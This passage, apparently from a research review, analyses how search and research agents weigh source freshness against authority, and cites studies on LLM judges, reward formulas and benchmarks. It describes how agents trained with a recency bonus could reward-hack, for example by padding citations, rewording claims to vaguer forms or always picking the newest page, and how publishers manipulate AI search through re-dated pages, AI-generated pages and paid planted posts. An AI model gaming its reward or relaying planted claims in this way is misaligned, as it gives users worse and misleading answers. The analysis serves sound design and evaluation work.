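An error of 0.91 matters less for comparing whole systems than for training an agent. Each system in the study had about 333 pages on average, enough for random errors to largely cancel out. But if a single report cites five pages and the errors are independent, its average freshness score will still be off by about 0.4 points. The highest and lowest of the 12 systems differed by 0.68. GRPO compares reports on the same question, so it could easily reward one report over another because of the judge's mistakes. Errors that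 always go in the same direction, such as marking down every old page, don't cancel out at all, and the agent would learn them.

### Freshness and authority in the scores

The scores for five of the 12 systems show how little freshness has to do with the overall ranking:

| System | Freshness | Domain authority | Relevance | Overall, out of 100 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.49 | 4.74 | 3.92 | 89.1 | 1 |
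| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.18 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Gensee | 4.34 | 4.10 | 4.44 | 81.8 | 3 |
| Google Search | 4.06 | 4.23 | 3.95 | 79.9 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.74 | 3.99 | 3.63 | 79.4 | 8 |

Gemini 3 Pro cited the freshest pages of all and came eighth. GPT-5 came first largely because of its scores for accuracy, objectivity and authority. (Yiying Zhang, one of the researchers, is also affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.)

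Jin and colleagues found that, across all the pages, the three authority criteria were correlated with one another, as were the three content criteria, while freshness had a correlation close to zero with every other criterion. They conclude that all the systems treat a page's age as entirely independent of its other qualities, but the data can't show how the systems choose because they include only the pages the systems chose. A freshness score does add information that the other scores lack, so a reward can't rely on an authority score to favour recent pages or to avoid them.

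Errors in the freshness score push its correlations towards zero, but they probably don't explain the whole result. If half of the variation in the scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.3 would still appear as about 0.2. Low variation in the scores may also weaken the correlations, since every system averaged more than 4 out of 5 on freshness.

Comparing types of query does show a relationship between authority and freshness. Queries that asked systems to verify factual claims drew pages with the highest scores for author, owner and domain authority, and the lowest for freshness. Shopping queries drew the freshest pages. Jin and colleagues suggest that authoritative content may appear in older, established sources, which fits the case of settled findings. A freshness score applied to every answer, like the recency bonus in the *Helicobacter* example, could therefore push agents away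 from good sources on factual questions.

It is harder to tell whether high scores go with correct answers. On the multi-step factual questions, Jin and colleagues report that systems with better scores for factual accuracy gave more correct answers, while those with better scores for author gave fewer. With only nine systems, chance could explain much of this. The results table also pairs the answers to these 20 questions with each system's source scores for all 100 queries, and with those scores the correlation for author is positive, at about 0.4. The study therefore gives no firm reason to discount named authors. It also provides little evidence about freshness, since the questions come from a 2018 dataset and few of them would have new answers.

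### When a visible date changes other scores

Showing an LLM judge a page's date may affect its scores on criteria unrelated to time. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding invented dates to passages that language models ranked by relevance. The study used 129 queries from two standard test collections, with 100 passages per query.

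Each model first ranked the passages without dates. The researchers then added "Published on" and a date to the start of every passage, giving the last-ranked passage January 1, 2025, the one above it January 1, 2024, and so on up to the first, which got 1926. The model then ranked the list again. A model that ignored the dates should keep the same order, and one that ranked only by date would reverse it.

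For the 76 queries from the 2022 collection, the results were as follows:

| Model | Average move, in places | Largest single move | Increase in average year of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.3 | 89 | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.8 | 85 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.7 | 81 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.4 | 83 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 | 2.3 | 86 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.3 | 87 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 79 | 1.4 |

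The largest move in either collection was 95 places, by a passage that GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked for a 2021 query. Moves that large were rare, and the average passage moved between two and five places. Because one place corresponds to one year, replacing the passage in 10th place with the one in 58th raises the average year of the top ten by 4.8 years. Llama 3 8B's change to the top ten is equivalent to one such replacement per query.

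Even that may overstate the effect of the dates. The original top ten have the oldest dates on the list, so replacing any of them, for any reason, makes the group look newer. The second ranking also starts from the output of the first, and another pass could move some passages even without dates. Reranking the same list without dates would show how much movement to expect. Assigning the dates in reverse order would also be a useful check, because a model that favours recent passages should then leave the top of the list mostly unchanged.

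Fang and colleagues also gave four open models pairs of passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. After a model chose one, they dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, then asked again. The models reversed up to 25% of their choices on average. This test is closer to the choice between two sources, but it has a similar weakness. The later date always went to the rejected passage, so a model that chose inconsistently would also appear to favour recent text.

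All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger model in both the Llama and Qwen families was less affected. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how much the dates would affect a current judge. They still give developers a reason to run the test on the judge they plan to use, which requires only a set of passages and some invented dates.

If a judge does have this bias, a reward can count freshness twice, once in the freshness score and again in a higher score for relevance or support. Jin and colleagues reduce the risk by scoring content and metadata in separate calls. The content call has no date field, although the page's text may still contain a date. Removing dates from the text would leave the judge unable to check claims such as "the recommended treatment as of 2026".

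### Fixed weights

Once a system has separate scores for age and authority, the simplest way to combine them is to give each a fixed weight. Chin (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Research with Large Language Models*, does this to assess search results in a research system called InfoMiner:

score = 0.4 × relevance + 0.3 × authority + 0.2 × freshness + 0.1 × completeness

Government and judicial sites have an authority score of 1.0, recognised industry platforms 0.85 and general sources 0.5. Authority has a weight of 0.3 and freshness 0.2. If two pages are equally relevant and complete, a government page leads a general one by 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, on authority. To overtake it, the general page's freshness score must be more than 0.15 / 0.2, or 0.75, higher.

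| Less authoritative page | More authoritative page | Freshness lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| General source | Government site | 0.75 |
| General source | Industry platform | 0.525 |
| Industry platform | Government site | 0.225 |

If freshness runs from 0 to 1, how well a lead of 0.75 protects authoritative sources depends on how quickly freshness falls with age, which Chin never defines. If the freshness score halved every year, a new general page would outscore a government page more than two years old. If it fell in a straight line to zero over ten years, the government page would have to be more than seven and a half years old.

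The straight line would rank the wrong source first for both halves of the *Helicobacter* question. Suppose the College's guideline and the 1984 paper both have an authority of 1.0, and the news item and the blog post are general sources. The news item leads the seven-year-old guideline by 0.7 on freshness, which is not quite enough to outrank it, so the outdated treatment advice comes first. The blog post leads the forty-year-old paper by 1.0, so it ranks above the original evidence. Halving freshness each year would correct the treatment ranking but still put the blog post above the paper.

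The American College of Gastroenterology is neither a government body nor an industry platform in the usual sense, so its guideline could get the same authority score as a blog, 0.5, unless someone adds the college to the system's list of recognised sources.

InfoMiner gives authority more weight than freshness when it assesses search results, but it puts freshness first when sources contradict each other. It then considers which source is more authoritative, and finally which one more sources confirm. Under this rule, InfoMiner would prefer a new page that described PPI triple therapy as standard treatment over the College's 2024 guideline. In a case study on competition between the United States and China, Chin found that authority alone was also inadequate for resolving conflicts between politically contested claims, and InfoMiner labelled each claim with its source's perspective instead.

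The formula assesses search results and is not a training reward. There is also no evidence that the formula's weights work well, because Chin says the reported experimental results come from simulations based on the system's design and expected performance.

Jin and colleagues also use fixed weights for their overall score. Each of the three content criteria counts one and a half times as much as each of the other five. One point of freshness therefore adds about 2.1 points out of 100, while one point on each of the three authority criteria adds 6.3 in total. If the 2017 guideline gets 2 for freshness and 5 for everything else, it scores 93.7. A current page with 3 for author, owner and domain and 5 for everything else scores 87.4. The outdated guideline wins unless the judge also notices that its advice is no longer accurate. If the judge lowers its factual accuracy to 2, its score falls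 to 84.2 and the current page wins. In this example, the ranking depends more on whether the judge knows the current answer than on the freshness score.

A plain average also gives each score a fixed weight. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepResearchGuard, a system that checks a research agent's work at several stages. A language model scores each source the agent finds from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, authority and timeliness, and the system averages the three scores. If two sources are equally helpful, one with 5 for authority and 1 for timeliness gets the same average as one with those scores reversed. If the model flags a source as malicious, its overall score drops to the minimum, regardless of its authority and timeliness.

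That override works only when the model recognises the source as malicious. Among the five models Huang and colleagues tested, GPT-5 had the best detection rate, at 33% or 35% depending on the measure. The sources it missed would have kept their ordinary scores for authority and timeliness. Like InfoMiner, DeepResearchGuard is not a training reward. It passes all the scores to the model that writes the report. Keeping authority and timeliness separate is still useful, because a later step could weigh them differently for each claim, which it can't do with the average alone.

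### Weighting support by source quality

The fixed-weight formulas score a page, but a citation reward scores the connection between a page and a claim. Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, suggest a way to include source quality in that connection. Their evaluation method, MiRAGE, scores reports based on text, audio or video. Like DR Tulu's citation reward, it checks support claim by claim. In an optional version, it multiplies the support by a quality weight:

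citation precision = average over all claims of (support × source quality)

If a report has four fully supported claims, two with sources of quality 1.0 and two with sources of quality 0.5, its citation precision is 0.75. Without the weighting for source quality, it would be 1.0.

Because the score multiplies support by source quality, a claim with no support scores zero however good its source is. If quality were added as a separate bonus, an agent could earn the bonus by attaching a government page to a claim that the page doesn't contain. But multiplication also gives a claim that a weak source fully supports (1.0 × 0.5) the same score as one that an excellent source only half supports (0.5 × 1.0). An agent trained on this score could learn to accept looser support in exchange for a better publisher.

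Another version scores each cited source separately and counts only the highest score for each claim. If a report cites both the 2024 guideline and a blog post for the recommended treatment, it gets full credit for the guideline and loses nothing for the blog post. This avoids penalizing a report for adding a plain-language explanation. It also lets an agent that is unsure whether to trust a newer or an older source cite both and receive the higher score, even if the two disagree.

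Martin and colleagues let the evaluator choose the quality weights. Their examples include giving low weights to misinformation and AI-generated material, and favoring news over social media or sources that contain more of the needed information. None concerns a source's age, although an evaluator could give a superseded document a lower weight. The comparisons between MiRAGE and human judgments use its standard form, so they don't show whether the weighted version agrees with people's views of a report.

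A single weight per source also doesn't work for a document like the 2017 guideline, which is out of date on treatment but not on the cause of ulcers. An evaluator would need a separate weight for each claim that cites it.

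## How a simple recency bonus is gamed

Suppose a research agent can support a claim equally well with an old clinical guideline or an unsigned page dated today. Any positive recency bonus makes citing the unsigned page score higher, and GRPO can magnify even a small bonus. Training then reinforces reports that cite the newest acceptable page, even if the agent never plans to exploit the bonus.

This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. *GRASP* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes it as learning to maximise easier intermediate signals while the final answers get worse. A page's date is a very easy signal because the agent can often see it in the search results, before reading anything that would show whether the page is right.

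### Adding authority to the reward

An authority term makes it costly to cite a weak page. Suppose the reward for each citation is

reward = support + *v* × authority + *w* × freshness

The guideline scores 0.9 for authority and 0.1 for freshness, while the unsigned page scores 0.2 and 1.0. With equal support, the unsigned page wins if

0.2*v* + 1.0*w* > 0.9*v* + 0.1*w*

This simplifies to *w* > (0.7 / 0.9) × *v*, or about 0.78*v*. The weak page can therefore win even if the developer gives recency less weight than authority. If both weights are 1, the weak page scores 1.2 and the other page scores 1.0.

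A developer could respond by halving the recency weight, which would put the guideline ahead, 0.95 to 0.70. But the agent can keep searching until it finds a new page with a little more authority, and the recency weight at which a new page outscores the guideline falls quickly as the page's authority rises.

| Authority of the page dated today | Recency weight above which it beats the guideline |
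|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.78*v* |
| 0.5 | 0.44*v* |
| 0.7 | 0.22*v* |
| 0.8 | 0.11*v* |

The developer would have to set the recency weight below 0.11*v* to keep a new page with an authority of 0.8 from outscoring the guideline. An accurate news item with an authority of 0.5 could then never outscore the superseded 2017 edition.

The bonus can also reward weaker support. In the citation reward that Shao and colleagues used for DR Tulu, a claim that drops from full to partial support loses 0.6 × 0.33, or about 0.2, before averaging over the claims. Suppose a developer adds *w* × freshness for each claim and averages that too. Replacing the guideline with the page dated today then gains 0.9*w*, so if *w* exceeds about 0.22, the new page earns a higher reward even when it only partially supports the claim.

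The agent also writes the claims, so it can reword them to keep them supported. If the new page is vague about treatment, the agent can replace "14 days of bismuth quadruple therapy" with "a combination of several drugs". The new page fully supports this wording, but a doctor learns much less from it. A rubric would detect the change only if one of its criteria required the specific regimen.

### Sums, means and maximums

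A report usually has several citations, so the developer has to combine their freshness scores into one bonus. The table compares three ways to do this, where old pages score 0.1 and new pages score 1.0.

| Citations in the report | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four old pages | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Four old pages and one new | 1.4 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Four old pages and six new | 6.4 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
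| One new page | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

If the recency bonus is summed over citations, each extra citation raises the reward, so the agent gains by attaching six recent pages to a claim that one source already supports. DR Tulu's support score would do little to prevent this, because the judge reads all of a claim's cited snippets together and the extra pages don't weaken the good one. Including authority in the sum doesn't help either, because an unsigned page still adds 0.2*v* + *w*, which is more than the agent would get by leaving it out.

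A discounted sum limits the gain from padding. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists such a reward in ReZero, a method that encourages search agents to retry. The first retry earns 1, the next γ, the next γ², and so on, provided the output has a valid format. If a recency bonus used the same rule with γ at 0.5, padding would still raise the reward, but the sixth new page would add only 0.03 and the total could never reach 2.

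A mean removes the reward for the number of citations but penalises every citation older than the report's average. The agent can raise the mean by adding new sources or removing old ones. Removing a citation normally leaves a claim unsupported, but the agent can drop the claim too. A report on *Helicobacter pylori* might then cover the latest treatment advice in detail and barely mention that the bacterium causes ulcers, because the best evidence for that is old.

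If the bonus uses the maximum, one new page anywhere in the report earns all of it. The agent can cite that page for a minor sentence and choose its other sources freely. This does the least damage of the three, since the guideline and the 1984 paper can stay, but it also achieves the least, because the agent has no incentive to cite the new page for the claim that needs it. Taking the maximum separately for each claim would fix that, but the agent could then add one token new page per claim.

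### What developers have rewarded instead

No published training run seems to have used a plain recency bonus, so the claim that agents would learn these habits is supported by argument but not by measurement. The closest examples reward finding the right period, which may not be the latest.

*Memory-T1* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about earlier conversations, with rewards for the correct answer, the right evidence, and consistency with the period the question concerns. The agent in *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) earns one reward for recognising whether a question needs a search limited to a time window, and another for choosing the right window. The second reward is zero when the question doesn't need a window. The paper adds these rewards because a model can reach the correct answer from the wrong window, and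 training on correctness alone would then reinforce the wrong choice.

*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) applies the idea to law, with training questions that span 13 amended versions. The reward covers format and correctness, so an old statute is the right source if it was in force at the relevant time. All three systems depend on training questions with known answers or labelled evidence, which developers usually lack when they train an agent to write open-ended reports.

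The evidence is better that search agents exploit easy rewards in general. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that agents trained only on whether the final answer is correct take shortcuts and invent supporting facts. It adds a reward for well-cited reasoning, which an attempt can earn only if its answer is correct. *GRASP* similarly withholds a bonus for using few steps unless the answer scores above 0.5, so that the agent can't collect it by guessing early. A recency bonus could have the same safeguard if the developer could tell whether each claim was right, but then the developer would have little need for the bonus.

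### How publishers respond

Publishers can adapt to a recency bonus too. They can't see the reward, but they can see which pages agents cite, and many of them want citations. Because they respond after the agent is in use, an agent can look reliable during training and then be used on a web where publishers have changed their pages to get cited.

#### Re-dated pages

The easiest way to game the bonus is to put a new date on an old page. In the example above, that raises the page's freshness from 0.1 to 1.0 with almost no effort, whereas raising its authority from 0.2 to 0.9 could take years. This works on an evaluator that uses the update date, and also on one that uses the publication date if the publisher changes that too. The new date may also raise the page's other scores if the judge is biased towards recent text.

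In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Martinez (2026) reviews 45 studies of how publishers try to get AI systems to use their pages. One study ran 252,000 trials with six language models and found that a recent date affected which source a model cited first, although relevance and position in the context mattered more. Martinez concludes that a recent date helps with time-sensitive queries but not necessarily with stable ones. A uniform recency bonus would weaken that distinction, so publishers would also benefit from putting newer dates on pages about settled topics.

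Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model had already been given the page. Martinez found no technique that consistently affected, across platforms and over time, whether AI systems find a page at all. Some of the studies also found that a tactic helps less as more publishers adopt it. If this is true of re-dating, it would hurt readers as well as publishers. Once all the competing pages show this month's date, none of them has an advantage over the others, readers can't learn anything about the content from its date, and publishers who leave honest dates rank last.

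#### Mass-produced pages

A publisher can also use a language model to write new pages cheaply. Nearly all such pages are recent, because good text generators became widely available only in late 2022, while pages written by people may date from any period. A recency bonus would therefore tend to favour AI-generated pages even if nobody produced them with the bonus in mind.

AI search engines already cite many AI-generated pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers retrieved the text of 19,154 pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. Pangram classified 3,056 of these pages, about 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini,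 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

These figures depend on the detector. It made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 by current language models, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If those articles were AI-generated, the true share is probably above 16%. But the audit covers only pages whose text the researchers could retrieve, and if none of the others were AI-generated, the share would be 12%. The detector's error rate is also unknown for health and environmental sites, where many of the flagged pages appeared.

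The audit did not check whether the flagged pages were accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos point out that AI-generated text isn't necessarily poor. It also didn't compare the pages' ages, so it can't show whether the engines chose them because they were new. But it does show that the pages would be hard to exclude by reputation. They came from 1,754 websites, two-thirds of which had only one flagged page. Some were on US government domains, mostly in a repository of research papers run by the National Institutes of Health. An evaluator that scores authority by domain would give that repository full marks. The researchers also checked 200 flagged pages for a statement that the publisher had used AI, and found none.

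#### Paid placement

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented a research topic and paid a vendor $14 to place claims about it where AI search platforms were likely to find them. The vendor published 13 posts on five public platforms within 28 minutes. Within an hour, an AI search platform had cited one of the posts and repeated distinctive details that the researchers had planted. Those details had not appeared in any answer before the purchase.

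This is a single case, and an invented topic is the easiest kind to promote because no other pages contradict the posts. In a larger experiment, the team published articles on an invented concept, an invented product and a matter of opinion, and tracked ten AI search platforms for a week. Eight of the ten cited an article on the invented concept. After a platform had first cited one of the articles, it did so in 63% of its later answers about the concept, but in only 19% of those about the matter of opinion, which people had already discussed widely. Over the week and across all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

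A false claim about *Helicobacter* treatment would have to compete with guidelines, trials and many health websites. The danger is greater in the first days after something changes, when few pages cover the new facts. A recency bonus also favours those few pages most strongly then, including any that someone has paid for.

Being new was not enough to get a post cited. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues published up to 40 articles on a blog they hosted themselves, and no AI search platform cited any of them within a week. Articles did much better on sites that the platforms already cited often. Current AI search therefore seems to give considerable weight to where a page appears, and too large a recency bonus could undo that. But a host's reputation is weak protection by itself, because 15 of 22 publishing platforms connected to often-cited sites had low or medium barriers both to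 opening an account and to posting.

### Testing models on misleading new pages

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of how models handle misleading new pages. Its set of tests, TREK, is built from 144 questions whose answers typically change over days or weeks. The questions come from three existing datasets: 49 from FreshQA, 31 from InfoDeepSeek and 64 from SealQA.

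First, the researchers let models search the live web. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1% of questions correctly, compared with 48.6% without search. To find out why it failed on the rest, they checked whether it had retrieved the necessary evidence. They also gave it only the correct pages and asked again. If it then succeeded, they mixed those pages with its original search results and asked once more. If it failed on the mixture, the other pages had distracted it.

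Errors in using the evidence contributed to 89% of the GPT-5.4 failures that the team reviewed, and problems with finding it contributed to 28%, with some failures involving both. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23%. Distraction was the main cause. These models therefore had more trouble choosing between conflicting pages than finding the right ones.

#### Why earlier tests missed the problem

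Two earlier benchmarks, LongSeal and HoH-QA, also require models to choose between conflicting dated documents. Hu and colleagues compared the dates and found that nearly all the wrong documents were older than the correct ones. A model could therefore get almost every question right by picking the newest document without comparing what the documents said, which would make a recency bonus look effective on these benchmarks.

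The team therefore built a test with a wider range of wrong pages. Each question comes with the correct pages and up to 20 others, and the model can't search for more. The wrong pages are of four kinds:

- outdated pages, which were correct when someone wrote them;
- pages that answer a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world, and are often newer than the correct page;
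- re-dated pages, which are outdated pages with a new date;
- fabricated pages, which are copies of correct pages with a key fact changed.

One example is the record for most Album of the Year wins. An outdated page says that Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied with four each. A page from 2026 names Taylor Swift, but only as the record holder among artists. A re-dated page presents the old tie as news, and a fabricated one gives the record to John Hanes with six.

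Three models answered the questions under increasingly difficult conditions. In the last two conditions, the re-dated and fabricated pages had invented web addresses, such as totally-real-news.info. The models could see the addresses in only one of these two conditions.

| Pages given to the model | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
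| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| With outdated pages and answers to similar questions | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With re-dated and fabricated pages as well | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Outdated pages lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by only 6.3 points. Adding re-dated and fabricated pages increased the loss to 27.8 points, and also hiding the pages' addresses increased it to 36.8. The number of wrong pages doesn't explain these larger losses. In a separate check on 64 questions with only outdated pages, accuracy was 62.5% with five pages and 57.8% with 20, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

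The results don't show how much of the harm came from re-dating and how much from fabrication, because the team always added both together. Some of the loss may also come from the instructions, which told the models to use the documents' dates to find the latest value that still held and didn't mention reliability. A model that followed them closely would often choose a re-dated page. The scores may therefore understate how well these models can judge sources, but they give a fair idea of what happens when a system prefers recent pages and someone has tampered with the dates.

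With addresses hidden, some questions may have had no identifiable answer. Two people checked 30 questions and found that the misleading pages had made none of them impossible to answer, but Hu and colleagues don't rule this out for the other questions. All three models are small or mid-sized, since testing GPT-5.4 itself would have cost nearly $900. Stronger models may resist misleading pages better.

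#### Dates, addresses and content

To see how much models relied on dates and web addresses, the researchers swapped them between correct and wrong pages without changing the text. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when they swapped dates between correct and outdated pages, and by 23.6 points when they swapped web addresses between correct pages and the re-dated and fabricated ones.

Hu and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on dates and sources, and less on content, to decide what to trust. The evidence is stronger for sources than for dates. A model that always chose the newest page would have lost far more than 7.3 points when the dates were swapped, so the models must have used other clues, perhaps including dates in the text. The larger figure, for sources, probably exaggerates how much a source's name matters on the ordinary web, where few unreliable sites have names as suspicious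 as totally-real-news.info.

#### Three attempted remedies

The team also tested three ways of processing the pages before the model answered. One is close to a fixed recency bonus. It multiplies each page's relevance by

2^(−(age in days / 365)²)

and passes on the ten pages with the highest scores. Age counts back from the end of the year that the question concerns. A two-year-old page has a weight of 0.06. If its publisher re-dates it to one month before the end of that year, the weight rises to 0.995, and the page's score is 16 times higher.

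With re-dated and fabricated pages present and addresses visible, this method did worse than giving the model every page. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 43.1% to 40.3%, Qwen's from 43.1% to 36.8%, and GLM's from 34.8% to 30.8%. The method also lowered all three scores slightly when the only wrong pages were outdated ones, which is the case it should suit. But when the addresses were hidden, it raised Qwen's score by about three points and GLM's by about four. Because the method also discards pages, its date weighting may not have caused all of these changes.

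Another method asks the model to filter the pages first and remove any that are irrelevant, superseded or untrustworthy. It was the most successful of the three for two of the models:

| Pages include re-dated and fabricated ones | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages, addresses visible | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| Filtered, addresses visible | 57.6% | 59.0% | 19.8% |
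| All pages, addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |
| Filtered, addresses hidden | 43.1% | 43.1% | 18.9% |

Filtering recovered about half of what GPT-5.4-mini had lost when it could see the addresses, and somewhat more for Qwen. This suggests that the models could recognise many of the bad pages but didn't look for them until instructed to. Against outdated pages and answers to similar questions, both models did about three points worse with filtering.

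The results for GLM are uncertain. The main results show filtering hurt it badly, but the paper's appendix gives overall scores of 41.4% and 36.4% for the same two tests, which would mean filtering helped. The appendix's scores for the separate datasets fit the lower figures, including 1.6% and 4.7% on the SealQA questions, compared with 61.3% when the only wrong pages were outdated. A drop this large looks more like a technical failure than poor source selection.

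The remaining method extracts a candidate answer and its evidence from every page, then compares them. When re-dated and fabricated pages were present and addresses were visible, it scored lower than the plain approach for all three models. None of the methods brought any model back to the score it had when given only the correct pages.

### What training data would need

Hu and colleagues didn't train a model, so the consequences for training are inferred. The most important inference is that an agent can learn to prefer new pages without any recency bonus. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the newest page is right for 97 of every 100 training questions. An agent that always picks the newest page gets an average reward of 0.97. An agent that compares the pages carefully but makes a mistake on one question in 20 gets 0.95, so training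 favours the shortcut. If the newest page were right for only half the questions, the shortcut would get 0.50 and training would favour careful comparison.

Training questions therefore need both new and old pages that are wrong. Some of the new ones should be re-dated or fabricated, and others should be genuine pages that answer a slightly different question. The set also needs old pages that are still right. TREK can't supply many of those because all its questions concern facts that change quickly. An agent trained only on such facts would be unlikely to learn that a forty-year-old paper can be the best source.

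Authority needs the same care. If every bad page in training has an absurd address, the agent can learn only to avoid absurd addresses. The large effect of swapping addresses in TREK suggests that models would readily learn this shortcut, so some wrong pages should come from respected publishers, as the 2017 guideline does, and some right ones from obscure sites.

Answer keys also need dates, because correct answers can change. When the team reviewed the questions with faulty reference answers, they traced 86% of the faults to facts or web pages that had since changed. An agent that finds the new answer on the live web would lose reward for being right, and over many such questions it would learn to trust older pages. Developers can prevent this by stating the as-of date in the question and saving the pages with it, as Hu and colleagues did for their controlled test. The saved pages stay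 consistent with the answer but can't be used to predict how publishers will behave later, so developers still have to add new kinds of misleading page as they appear.

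## When the older source is right and when it is out of date

In 1984 the US Supreme Court decided *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, and for the next forty years American judges deferred to federal agencies on what unclear laws meant. The *Helicobacter* paper dates from the same year. Scoring by age gives both documents the same score, even though the Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 and the finding about ulcers still stands.

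Judging a source by its date conflates its age with whether a later statement has superseded its claim and whether anyone has checked the claim since. An agent should replace a superseded source and check an unchecked one, but age alone doesn't justify doing either.

### Old, superseded and unchecked

A document's age depends only on its date and today's, but whether it has been superseded depends on another document. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) defines one document as superseding another if it is of a kind that can override the other, comes later, and concerns the same thing. A Supreme Court ruling can supersede an earlier ruling on the same constitutional question, and a patch announcement can supersede a notice that the same software flaw has no fix. A blog post about the ruling is later and on the same subject, but it doesn't supersede the ruling because a blog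 post can't override a court's decision.

This definition suits courts, regulators and guideline panels, but scientific findings rarely have an official successor. Evidence against them builds up over years, and experts may disagree about when it is enough.

A source is unchecked if nobody has recently compared its claim with new evidence. The Cochrane Collaboration publishes systematic reviews, which combine the studies on a medical question, and intends to update them periodically. In *The epidemiology of systematic review updates*, Bastian, Doust and colleagues followed 177 reviews that Cochrane had updated in 2003. By the end of 2018, the median review had gone seven years without another update. Yet the 2003 updates had substantially changed the conclusions of only 2.8% of the reviews, or about five. Most of the reviews that went years without an update were therefore probably still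 right, although a reader couldn't tell which. Cochrane also declares some reviews stable, so an old date can mean that Cochrane decided no update was needed.

### When the older source is the right one

The paper that first reported a finding is the best evidence of who found what and when. A later retelling can only match it or introduce mistakes. But the original paper can't show that the finding held up, so a claim that it did also needs a later source.

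Laws and standards stay in force until someone repeals or replaces them. A 1990 textbook that explained *Chevron* correctly was still right on that point in 2023 and went out of date only when the Supreme Court overruled the case in 2024. Until then, a newer article that misdescribed the rule would have been a worse source.

An older source is also better when later pages only repeat it. If ten news articles describe one large trial, the trial report contains the doses, the exclusions and the size of the effect, and the articles add no evidence. New studies often don't change the conclusion either. Turner, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?*, examined 44 topics in Australia's stroke guidelines, which a panel updates continually. Between 2017 and the paper's publication, the panel added new studies to 40 of the topics but changed its recommendations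 on only 16. The researchers conclude that new evidence mostly supports existing recommendations.

Questions about the past can reverse the usual preference for newer sources. Someone who asks how an American court would have treated an agency's reading of a law in 2010 will get the right answer from a 2009 textbook and the wrong one from a 2025 page that describes only current law.

### How long reviews and guidelines last

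Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, measured how soon reviews needed updating because of new evidence. They checked 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures from 1995 to 2005, all based on randomised or quasi-randomised trials, for two kinds of signal. A quantitative signal was a change in statistical significance, or a change of at least 50% in effect size, for a main outcome or deaths. A qualitative signal was new information that would affect doctors' decisions, such as a newly discovered harm.

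Half of the reviews had a signal within 5.5 years, 23% within two years and 15% within one. For 7%, the signal appeared before the review was published. These figures fit the constant-rate calculation fairly well. A half-life of 5.5 years implies that 22% of reviews go out of date within two years, though it also implies only 12% within one year and none by the day of publication. Part of the gap comes from the delay between searching the literature and publishing the review. Only 4% of the reviews had a signal within a year of the end of the literature search, and 11% within two years.

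Whole guidelines last about as long. *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* describes a study in which Shekelle and colleagues assessed 17 guidelines with clinical experts. They estimated that 90% were still valid after 3.6 years but only half after 5.8. If the risk of going out of date were constant, it would have taken nearly 24 years for half to go out of date. The risk therefore seems to have risen steeply with age, whereas Karhade found that it fell for Wikipedia facts. Seventeen guidelines are too few to establish how the risk changes with age, but small changes may well accumulate until a guideline needs revising.

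Reviews go out of date sooner in research areas that publish quickly. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a suggested median lifetime of just under three years for reviews in such areas. It also describes updating a review of animal studies of nerve pain, where a search after three years found 11,000 new publications to screen.

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) kept its COVID-19 advice as "living" guidelines, searching for new evidence every week and revising recommendations individually. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 of these recommendations from March 2020 to August 2022.

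| Type of document | What ended its life | Median life |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines, Shekelle's study | Need for an update | 5.8 years |
| Reviews of treatments | Signal for an update | 5.5 years |
| Ordinary NICE guidelines | Going out of date | 5 years |
| NICE COVID-19 recommendations | Update or withdrawal | 2 years |
| NICE COVID-19 recommendations on drugs | Update or withdrawal | 11 months |

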